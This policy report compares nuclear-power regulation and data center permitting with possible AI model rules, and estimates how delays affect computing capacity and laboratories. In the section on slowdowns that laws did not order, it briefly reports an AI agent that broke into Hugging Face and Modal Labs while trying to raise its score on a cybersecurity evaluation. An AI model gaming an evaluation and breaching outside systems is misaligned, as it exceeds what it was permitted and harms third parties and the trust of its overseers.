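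The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, could not keep up with its regulatory work. Between 1965 and 1970, its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

NEPA then added another review. The commission had planned to rely on other agencies' environmental studies, and to discuss the environment in licensing hearings only if someone raised it. In *Calvert Cliffs'* (1971), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the commission could not "sit back, like an umpire", and had to consider environmental effects itself at every stage. The magazine *Resources* reported that year that the decision would reopen the review of 97 reactors. But the commission did not order a general halt to construction. In November it let work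 continue at Calvert Cliffs because stopping would have been very expensive.

The commission also proposed in June 1971 to cut the radiation that plants could release in routine operation by a factor of about 100. Most plants were already releasing less than 3% of the old limit in liquids and less than 1% in gases, so the new levels were close to what many had achieved. The principle behind the change became known as ALARA, for "as low as reasonably achievable". Under a fixed limit, a plant that complies needs no further reductions, whereas ALARA can make a better filter a requirement once it is affordable. Critics call this a ratchet, though the main cost studies give no separate figure for it.

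Rule changes made during construction more clearly raised costs. In 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, using a candle to look for air leaks, set fire to the cables that ran the safety systems, and new fire rules followed. Late in the decade the regulator introduced earthquake rules for piping. The Office of Technology Assessment (1984), in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, reported that pipe supports costing several hundred dollars were replaced by restraints with shock absorbers that cost many thousands. Structural steel supports for nuclear plants cost two to three times as much as supports of the same quality for other buildings, almost entirely because of quality-control procedures. Craft labor rose from about 3.5 hours per kilowatt for plants that started construction in 1967 to 21.6 for those due for completion in 1982 to 1985.

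In March 1979 a stuck valve and operator errors caused about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to melt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation in 1975, stopped issuing operating licenses. It allowed fuel loading and low-power testing again in February 1980, issued a full-power license that August, and granted more than 40 others over the next nine years. It also required evacuation plans, which gave state governments a way to obstruct a plant. New York refused to help plan for the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, and the utility eventually agreed not to operate it. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire received its operating license in 1990, 17 years after its owners applied for a construction permit. The small Yankee Rowe plant had needed four years, from 1956 to 1960.

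The market for new reactors had collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Orders fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine by the end of September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, found that about 40% of all cancellations came before 1979 and that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The rules that followed the accident therefore cannot have started the decline, though earlier rules could have.

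### How much of the cost regulation explains

After adjusting for inflation, a nuclear plant due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as one completed in 1971, while the cost of coal plants about tripled. Coal plants took about 58 months to build at the start of the period and 60 at the end. Reactor construction times rose from about 60 months to an average of 120 for plants with permits from 1971 to 1974, so something particular to reactors was slowing them. The Office of Technology Assessment blamed a major increase in regulatory complexity, and possibly also the strains of rapid growth, such as incomplete designs and inexperienced supervisors.

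Its most direct evidence comes from pairs of plants that one company built and meant to be identical, except for regulatory changes and some improvements in management. Florida Power & Light's second St. Lucie reactor, completed in 1983, cost about 50% more than the first, completed in 1976. Commonwealth Edison expected its two Byron reactors to cost about 90% more than the Zion pair it had finished a decade earlier. Though there are only two comparisons, they suggest that new requirements could add half or more to the cost of a reactor, even at a utility that had built one before.

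Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied 107 American plants in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. They then divided the cost of one standard reactor type into 61 accounts and found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987.

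That figure includes more than the effect of regulation, because some of the extra engineers and supervisors were there to satisfy inspectors and others were there because the project was badly run. To separate the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modeled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radiation in during an accident. They attributed about 30% of the rise in its direct cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with the work. They attributed another 30% to research and redesign, some of it for safety, and the remaining 40% or so to falling productivity not directly tied to any rule. The first 30% could understate the effect of regulation, since rules also influenced the redesign and perhaps the workers' morale. These shares also apply only to the containment building, whose direct cost was 3% to 4% of the plant's total.

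The engineering firm that compiled the underlying cost data for the Department of Energy blamed regulation much more. It attributed most of the increase from 1976 to 1987 to "accountability type requirements", a category that covered regulatory reviews, inspections, testing and writing procedures. This was the judgment of engineers inside the industry, and the category included some activities, such as project control, that would exist without a regulator.

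*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) models the cost gap between well-run and ordinary projects, using two estimates for the same size of reactor in 1987. Before interest, the well-run project cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months, while the median one cost $2.53 billion and took 98. With interest, the gap was $1.31 billion. Work that crews had to redo caused 47.7% of the gap, and low productivity caused 30.1%. The model attributes 36.1% of the redone work to the regulator, or about 17% of the whole gap, before counting any part the regulator played in lost productivity or interest.

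Forsyth and colleagues reach 36.1% by assuming that the regulator caused all the work that crews redid because the design was incomplete. Koomey and Hultman blame the industry for incomplete designs, since utilities began some reactors with as little as 10% of the design finished. Both may be right about the same plant, because a builder who starts without a full design is the most vulnerable to rule changes. The model also leaves out any burden that fell equally on both projects, so it cannot estimate what a reactor would have cost under lighter rules.

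### Demand, interest and management

Electricity demand grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 and by 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. Utilities had planned for the old rate, and by 1982 their planned capacity exceeded peak demand by about 33%, compared with a usual target of 15% to 20%. Koomey and Hultman rank the slowdown among the most important causes of the halt. It explains the cancellations well, but not why individual reactors took so long. Plants with permits from 1971 to 1974 took more than nine years on average even if utilities had not deliberately delayed them. Slow demand also does not explain why utilities chose coal over nuclear. They still planned to complete about 43 gigawatts of coal plants from 1988 to 1991, but only 11 gigawatts of nuclear.

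Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which hurt any project that had to borrow for a decade before it sold anything. Delay by itself mattered less than that rate suggests. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that, with 7% inflation and 12% interest, stretching construction from eight years to twelve raises the final cost by about half, but by only about 14% in constant dollars. Delay therefore explains far less of the fivefold rise in cost than the extra work does. High rates probably did more harm by weakening utilities' finances. Almost 80% of utilities had bond ratings of AA or better in 1970, but fewer than a quarter did in the early 1980s.

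The best evidence for poor management is that costs varied so widely under a single regulator. In 1982 dollars, Shoreham cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, while Duke Power's McGuire plant in North Carolina cost $840. Higher wages and shorter building seasons made plants in the Northeast 30% to 40% more expensive, but that explains only part of the fourfold difference. Each site a utility had already built lowered the cost of its next one by 8% to 10%. In a survey of workers from the period, craft laborers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they were waiting for materials and tools, working in crowded areas, or scheduled in conflict with other crews.

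Repeating a design did not reliably lower costs in the United States, though people often blame one-off designs as well. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four most common reactor designs. But plants of the same design still differed in their details, and an earlier study they cite found that standardization had reduced costs in both the United States and France.

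Regulation was a major cause of the cost increase and, judging by the paired plants, raised costs enough to make an otherwise competitive reactor uncompetitive. But McGuire's owners built their plant under the same rules for a quarter of what Shoreham cost. The country also had too many power plants, so even a cheap reactor would have had trouble finding a buyer.

### Other countries kept building

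Reactor costs did not rise everywhere, which suggests that reactors were not bound to become expensive. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, 58% of all those ever built. Costs rose by far the fastest in the United States, while in South Korea they fell continuously. The Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, notes that South Korea began by importing mature foreign designs and that a single utility designs, builds and owns all its plants.

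Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that leaving out interest hides much of what a reactor costs, and that the original study ignored problems with the French data. Interest made up about 65% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1970s, though much of it only compensated lenders for inflation. Little independently audited cost data is available from South Korea, Japan or China, so the fall in Korean costs is less certain than the rise in American ones.

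France is the closest comparison, since it expanded nuclear power at about the same time and had no accident like Three Mile Island. Grubler concluded in 2010 that French reactors became more expensive as the country gained experience. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found a much milder cost increase than in the United States. Either way, France finished its program and now gets most of its electricity from reactors. A single state-owned utility ordered the reactors in long series, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a steadier regulator from that of a steadier customer. Flamanville 3, a more recent French reactor, ran far over budget and schedule, as did new plants in Finland and the U.S. state of Georgia.

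China also built reactors in series. In one year of the mid-2010s, seven of the world's new reactors were a single Chinese model, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet*. The American halt therefore did not stop nuclear power worldwide. Heninger argues that it slowed research everywhere, since countries still build reactor types developed before 1970. But buyers may prefer old types, because the countries with the best record on cost achieved it by repeating a proven design.

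### Whether easier licensing brings reactors back

The United States has tried before to revive the nuclear industry by making licensing easier. After Seabrook and Shoreham, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved to replace its two permits with one. In the early 2000s Congress raised the agency's budget by two-thirds to handle an expected wave of applications that did not come, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). Only two projects began construction. The owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion, and by then the estimated cost of Vogtle in Georgia had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion. Natural gas had also become cheap, which reduced the value of a faster license.

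The latest reforms are the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order by President Trump. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, places both in a series of reform attempts going back to 1979. The two latest reforms are too recent to show how much regulation mattered. St. Lucie's second reactor, one of the faster plants of its generation, took six years to build, so a large reactor begun on the day the act passed would still be unfinished. The Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2025) blame lengthy reviews for delaying and often derailing reactors that could power AI data centers, but include no figures. Even if construction surged, it would be hard to tell how much the reforms had contributed, because data centers have raised demand for electricity while the rules have eased.

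### What carries over to AI

A few companies supplied America's reactors and a few now train frontier models, so a regulator can reach the whole industry in both cases. The rules for nuclear power also changed quickly, as the rules for AI do now. The damage to nuclear power came from rules that changed when plants were half built and forced crews to tear out finished work. Training a model takes months, and a laboratory can usually add a new safety test at the end without undoing anything. The closest equivalent in AI would be a rule about training data or methods that forced a laboratory to restart a training run.

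After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could immediately stop new plants from starting, because none could run without its license. No American regulator could do the same to AI models after a comparable accident unless lawmakers first created an approval requirement.

Reactors also serve only the grid they are connected to, so a customer in Ohio could not buy France's cheap electricity. Anyone can copy an open-weight model across a border in minutes, so a country that slowed its own laboratories could still end up using foreign models. American utilities had spare capacity when reactor costs rose, while demand for AI is growing fast enough that developers can absorb costs that would have ended a reactor project. Utilities that gave up on reactors could also buy coal plants, which made the same electricity, whereas a laboratory that gave up on its next frontier model would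 have no equivalent product to sell.

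## Whether permits and moratoria slow the supply of computing power

A laboratory can train and release a frontier model without anyone's approval, but the data center that houses its chips needs several approvals. A developer usually has to get zoning approval from a city or county, a stormwater permit before clearing the land, and a connection to the electric grid. A site that will generate its own electricity from gas also needs an air pollution permit. These are approval gates, like a reactor's construction permit and operating license, and during 2026 opponents pressed officials across the United States to withhold approval. The fights over data centers are the most direct test so far of whether procedure slows AI, but published estimates of their effect vary widely.

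The industry measures data centers in gigawatts of electric power. One gigawatt can supply about a million American homes. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs two data centers near Memphis with an estimated combined capacity of about one gigawatt.

### The conflicting counts

The most alarming American figure comes from Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), published several months later by the law firm McGuireWoods, gives a total of only $64 billion, so the two totals cannot measure the same thing.

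Sightline Climate (2026), an energy data firm, expected 30% to 50% of the data center capacity due worldwide in 2026 to be delayed past the end of the year. It tracked 777 data centers larger than 50 megawatts (0.05 gigawatts) announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026. In February, about 5 gigawatts of that capacity was under construction and up to 11 showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A large data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

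The research firm SemiAnalysis got a much smaller number by checking American projects one at a time against the restrictions that applied to them. According to *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (Tom's Hardware, October), the firm's analyst Maya Barkin found that three projects, with about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoriums, were likely to be delayed. In most other cases, the moratorium did not cover the site or the permit the project still needed, or it would expire before the developer needed the permit. The audit left out a statewide freeze in Texas. A month earlier, the firm had estimated the capacity likely to be delayed at 1.5 of about 20 gigawatts.

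The number of moratoriums is uncertain. Moratorium Nation (2026), a public inventory, listed 148 in force in April, but it included bans on solar farms, wind farms and battery storage. *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble*, in the newsletter Interconnected, counted 55 active data center moratoriums that month and 183 by August. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) put the number above 300 by late October. Local governments passed 173 moratoriums in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025.

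### Why the counts disagree

Many data centers are announced without a realistic plan to build them. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a 400-megawatt campus in Texas, with a first phase to open in early 2026, while it was still looking for developers and customers. A year later there had been no news of it, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). A tracker that relies on the announced dates will count such a project as delayed. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, take a project seriously once its developer has at least two of three things: land, a definite source of power, and permits.

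Announcing a project costs little, and developers often announce several at once to see which site gets permits and power first, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. In April the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large electricity users, mostly data centers, compared with the state's record peak demand of about 85 gigawatts. A Texas law then required applicants to prove that they controlled a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study, and speculative requests slowed. This procedural burden may have helped serious developers, since fewer speculative projects were in the queue with them.

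The counts also treat delay and cancellation differently. Data Center Watch adds blocked and delayed projects together, so a campus that lost two months counts the same as one that nobody will build. Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations by February. A developer who expects to lose a local vote may withdraw before it, so that other counties cannot cite the rejection, and then propose the same project elsewhere.

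Dollar totals are hard to convert into computing power. Meta's expanded campus in Louisiana would cost more than $50 billion for 5 gigawatts, according to ACEC's *Pausing Progress?*, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX's planned campus at Starbase in Texas would cost $24 billion and have a 750-megawatt power plant, or about $32 billion per gigawatt if the plant matches the site's needs. Some budgets probably include the chips and others only the buildings and power equipment. Data Center Watch's $130 billion would buy about 13 gigawatts at the first price and about 4 at the second. A single campus in New Mexico has a budget of $165 billion, more than all 75 projects together, so including one such campus would more than double the total.

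Finally, Data Center Watch counts only the effects of local opposition, while Sightline's forecast covers delays from any cause. The main causes it found were limited power and possible shortages of grid equipment, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). Several large manufacturers have sold their main electrical equipment three to four years ahead, and in some cities a grid connection takes seven to ten years. In New Jersey, a developer new to the American market promised the first 50 megawatts of a data center in four months but took 10 or 11, because suppliers delivered late and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer than building the shell.

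SemiAnalysis's project-by-project audit is the best evidence of the three for capacity due within about a year. The firm checks local filings against satellite images. Its forecast of how much capacity the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in the six months to June. The firm sells its forecasts to investors and technology companies and keeps part of its method secret, so outsiders can't fully check them.

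A more important limitation of the audit is that SemiAnalysis leaves improbable projects out of its near-term forecasts, so a moratorium that stops a proposal early never appears as a delay. Knuhtsen and colleagues think this hardly matters, because developers have far more proposed sites than they can use. That is reasonable while most places allow data centers, but less so as restrictions spread. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) identified 703 counties with a proposed data center project and 445 counties with a restriction in place by October 2026, though the two groups only partly overlap.

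### A project that permits did delay

The New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, has Oracle as its tenant and would help supply OpenAI with computing power. Its developers planned to power it with gas. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source of pollution and faces heavier requirements, so they applied for permits for two plants, with limits of 248.9 and 249.97 tons. State officials replied that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026 the officials postponed their decisions from April to July and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments and the applicant's plans to change its filings.

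Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and proposed fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. But fuel cells also need gas, and New Mexico's land office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission objected that the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route, and in May, after the deadline for fixing this had passed, the agency opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power from 2027 to 2029. In June, Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver in the first half of 2027.

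In this case, permits clearly delayed computing power meant for a frontier developer, by up to two years. The developers made their position worse by designing the plants to fall just below a threshold. They also had not secured their turbines, which the application listed "depending on availability for purchase", so some delay was likely even with prompt approval. SemiAnalysis considers such cases rare. In its experience, local opposition seldom stops a well-funded project of this size but often adds months.

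### What the states did

Maine nearly became the first state to ban new data centers, but its governor vetoed the bill in April 2026. The ban would have stopped almost no construction, because developers had plans for less than 5 megawatts in the whole state.

New York went further on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order pausing some state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that cloud and AI companies use. It was the first statewide moratorium. SemiAnalysis estimated that the order had delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of data center capacity by the end of October.

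Texas matters far more, because developers plan to build about a quarter of the country's new AI infrastructure there. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott called the state the "epicenter of AI development". In August 2026, as rural opposition grew, he ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection and paused new connections during the audit. On September 21 he told the state's environmental commission to stop issuing permits for data center projects. Developers who can't connect to the grid can burn gas on site, but only with an air permit, so the second order closed a way around the first.

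Regulators continued some permitting during the freeze. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. These included at least six new stormwater permits, which allow crews to start clearing and digging, according to *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026). An automated filing system had let some applications through. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the commission suspended 17 construction approvals, shut the system down and asked for paper applications. An order to stop issuing permits evidently needs some weeks to take effect in an agency used to issuing them automatically.

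Abbott lost reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift the pause after the vote. Ten days later his office told the commission that the grid operator had finished gathering information on how data centers affect nearby communities. This was only one of the audit's subjects, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). After an eight-week freeze, the commission was issuing permits again by November 16, and one of the first went to a gas plant for SpaceX's Starbase campus.

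Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argued in July that moratoriums work only if governments use the time to gather information and share it with residents. Texas did gather information, and 433 of the 465 projects it asked had replied by November 5. But the state reopened permitting before the public could read the study that had justified closing it. ERCOT plans to publish the findings on December 10.

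Pennsylvania made its state permits conditional on local consent and self-funded energy infrastructure. Oregon extended an earlier freeze on the use of state land to cover air and water permits, and that freeze runs until July 2027.

Developers can also challenge local moratoriums in court, whereas lawsuits over environmental review usually come from a project's opponents. Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* (2026), the source of the national inventory, reported litigation in several places by April. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* explains that a local government generally has to apply its moratorium without discrimination and for a valid public purpose, such as protecting health or infrastructure. A developer can therefore challenge a ban that singles out one company or serves no clear purpose. But a temporary moratorium may expire before a court rules,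 so waiting or moving is often cheaper than suing.

### Why 2027 looks secure and 2028 does not

In its fullest forecast, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), published two days before the election, SemiAnalysis expected 33.8 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027 across the 20 largest state markets, about three-quarters of it already under construction. A moratorium on new approvals would come too late to stop most of those sites. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast more than 50 gigawatts worldwide for the year, about as much as the world had built through 2024. They found over 24 gigawatts at 40 campuses, most of them more than half finished.

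The forecast for 2028 is 62.2 gigawatts in the United States alone, and developers haven't started building most of it. Close to 30% is in Texas. Barkin and colleagues looked at 20 candidates for governor and found that nine wanted to pause construction and 11 wanted to impose conditions, with both parties split about evenly. Barkin and colleagues worry much less about conditions than about pauses, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change its cooling system and then go ahead, but it can do nothing about a permit that the state has stopped issuing.

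Barkin and colleagues calculated that if the candidates who wanted a pause won everywhere they were running, their states would contain roughly 30 gigawatts of the capacity planned for 2028. If the less restrictive candidates won, the figure would be 5.7 gigawatts. *The great data centre slowdown has begun* (Khanna, 2026) reports that Democrats who had promised to pause or rein in data centers then won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Texas accounts for more than half of the 30 gigawatts.

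Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and can replace Abbott's directives that day. She has called for a moratorium on any new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. The legislature's regular session ends on May 31, and new laws would generally take effect on September 1. Since the election she has tried to reassure business, saying she does not hate data centers, only the way they take advantage of Texas. A short pause, a long pause and a negotiated settlement all remain possible.

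### How much growth a delay costs

SemiAnalysis expects about 38 gigawatts to come online in the United States in 2027. If the country starts the year with 38 gigawatts, its capacity would double to 76. If all 2.3 gigawatts in Barkin's audit were due in 2027 and slip past December, capacity at the end of the year would instead be 73.7 gigawatts, which is 3% lower. Assuming capacity grows by the same percentage every week, that is a delay of roughly two weeks.

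The lost growth in weeks is 52 × ln(planned ÷ actual) ÷ ln(planned ÷ starting capacity), which here is 52 × ln(76 ÷ 73.7) ÷ ln(76 ÷ 38), or about 2.3 weeks. This result depends little on the assumed starting capacity. If the country had started with 76 gigawatts and planned to add the same 38, the slip would lower year-end capacity by 2% and set growth back about 2.6 weeks.

A long Texas freeze would mostly affect 2028. Suppose the country starts 2028 with 76 gigawatts and plans to add 62.2 that year, including 18 in Texas spread evenly over the year. If a freeze beginning on January 19, 2027, delays every affected site by the length of the freeze, a six-month freeze would push half of the affected capacity into 2029.

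| Length of freeze | Share of Texas capacity still needing a permit | Capacity that misses the end of 2028 | Reduction in US capacity | Growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To May 31, 2027 | Half | 3.3 GW | 2.4% | About 2 weeks |
| To September 1, 2027 | Half | 5.5 GW | 4.0% | About 3.5 weeks |
| To September 1, 2027 | All | 11.1 GW | 8.0% | About 7 weeks |
| One full year | All | 18 GW | 13% | About 12 weeks |

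If every state in SemiAnalysis's 30-gigawatt scenario froze permits for a year and all of that capacity was delayed, the country would end 2028 with 22% less capacity than planned, putting it about five months behind.

These figures probably overstate the effect of a freeze. A developer can order transformers and line up financing while it waits, so the permit may not delay completion. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also think that chips may replace data centers and power as the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. If so, finishing a data center sooner would not add computing power until chips were available for it. However, the calculation leaves out projects that investors abandon because they no longer trust the state to issue permits.

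A national average is also a poor guide to the effect on any one laboratory. A company short of capacity can put its next training run ahead of other uses, so a 3% national shortfall need not reduce the computing power used to train the best models. But a laboratory that relies on a single campus may lose much more than the average if that campus is delayed.

### What opponents object to

The people who block data centers mostly aren't trying to slow AI. They object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise, pollution from gas generators, and the small number of permanent jobs the buildings bring. Voters also resent tax breaks and deals that local officials made without consulting them. In an August poll in Texas, 57% of registered voters opposed a data center in their own community (Bickerton 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk's plans*). On November 3, voters favored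 restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

Engineering solutions do not always ease these worries. *The Political Backlash to Data Centers* (Rinehart, 2026) describes an argument about a data center on a community Facebook page in central Illinois. The cooling system would recycle its water and the owner would pay for the necessary power lines, but commenters still feared for their water and their bills.

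Hinojosa's demands would require developers to hire licensed union labor, stop using nondisclosure agreements and prove that households won't pay more for power or water. The state would end subsidies, and communities would get a say in where data centers go. These conditions don't depend on what the computers will do, so a data center built to train frontier models would face the same ones as a data center that stores photographs.

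Companies can meet many such demands with money, and some have started making concessions. Amazon's cloud division has dropped nondisclosure agreements for its data center projects, and developers have begun to offer credits toward household electricity bills. Local opponents are therefore unreliable allies for people who want to slow AI because they think it is dangerous. A neighbor who objects to higher bills may stop objecting once the developer agrees to pay them.

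## Whether rules on AI models slow the laboratories

Unlike a data center, an AI model needs no permit that its opponents could contest. But officials do have some power over models, and a laboratory might slow down to stay out of trouble. This is more likely the more that power resembles environmental review, which became slow because it combined a required approval, outsiders who can sue, and judges who can halt the work.

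### AI law beside environmental review

| | NEPA | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must work wait for an official decision? | Yes | No, though New York and Illinois require a filing first | No |
| Who enforces the rules? | Anyone a faulty review might harm, by suing | Mainly the state attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
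| What usually follows a bad document? | A judge blocks the project until the agency corrects it | A civil penalty | A fine, and possibly withdrawal of the model |

No official in any of these places decides whether a training run may begin. New York's filing condition comes closest to requiring permission, since a large developer that forgot to file could in theory be training a model illegally, but the small daily fine would hardly stop a run.

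The European Commission has the strongest power over a release because it can order a model withdrawn, and its fines are much larger than American state penalties. A $1 million state penalty equals about eight minutes of revenue at the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was on course to earn last summer, while the European maximum of 3% of annual turnover equals 11 days of revenue for any company. A laboratory would be unlikely to delay a finished model for weeks to avoid the state penalty. It might do so to avoid a European withdrawal order, although the order would come after the release and only if the AI Office chose to act.

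A frontier developer also has less reason than a highway department to spend an extra year making its documents safe from challenge, because it faces fewer enforcers. A highway department has to write for every possible plaintiff, while the developer has to satisfy only an attorney general with many other duties and, from 2028, an Illinois auditor.

### Slowdowns that laws did not order

Laboratories sometimes slowed their own work in 2026, and in the best-known cases they gave reasons other than the law. By late July, an AI agent trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the cloud company Modal Labs. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic temporarily changed its pace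 around the start of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Meanwhile the models kept improving quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluator METR estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. Most of that growth came after the EU's first duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

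These figures rule out a drastic slowdown but not a modest one. If the laws had made progress 5% slower, the doubling time without them would have been about 3.4 months, and no one could tell that from 3.6. A one-time delay would be even harder to detect. METR's figures cover public models, so if every laboratory had released each model six weeks later, the longest horizon on any given day would be about a quarter shorter, but the doubling time would still be 3.6 months.

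AI's growing share of research work could also hide a slowdown caused by regulation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

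### Where the review falls

A future law might require models to pass a review. How much this slowed a laboratory would depend on how long the review took and when in the process it happened. Suppose a laboratory takes 120 days to train each model, starts the next as soon as the last is finished, and releases each model the day its training ends. A new law then requires a 90-day review.

| Position of the review | Days on which three successive models finish training | Day the public gets the third model | Delay to the third model |
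|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 120, 240, 360 | 360 | None |
| Before release | 120, 240, 360 | 450 | 90 days |
| Before training, starting when the previous run ends | 210, 420, 630 | 630 | 270 days |
| Before training, overlapping with the previous run | 210, 330, 450 | 450 | 90 days |

A 90-day review before release delays every model by the same amount. The delays don't accumulate, because the laboratory trains the next model during the review, and its employees can use the finished model as soon as training ends. Customers, however, get each model later. At METR's doubling rate, 90 days is about four-fifths of a doubling, so the best public model would have a time horizon of about 15 hours instead of 27. The laboratory also can't sell the model during the review, which could leave it with less money for the next one.

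A review before training adds 90 days to every generation if it can begin only when the previous run ends, so the third model is nine months late. A laboratory could avoid most of this delay by submitting its next plan while the current model was still training, but it would have to settle the plan before it knew how the current model had turned out, and any important change might restart the review.

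A law could also put the review after training but before the company's own researchers may use the model. Suppose the new model would make them 30% faster than the old one. During a 90-day wait, they would do work that would have taken 69 days with the new model, so the review delays them by 21 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, the delay is 45 days. If it would have made no difference, there is no delay. This kind of review therefore slows development more as AI does more of the research.

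annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out such a rule in detail. The developer would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters) and could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. It would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and in an emergency the auditor could release one named version early. The developer could keep training the model throughout. annawang considered making the wait block further training too, but thought that developers would then submit fewer versions for testing, and that delayed training would create an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of better methods waiting for the next run.

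### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has since delayed a model before training it. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and other projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

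Amodei said the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's parameters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". A legal review before training might force a similar decision on a company, so the effects of Anthropic's delay are a rough guide to what such a review would do.

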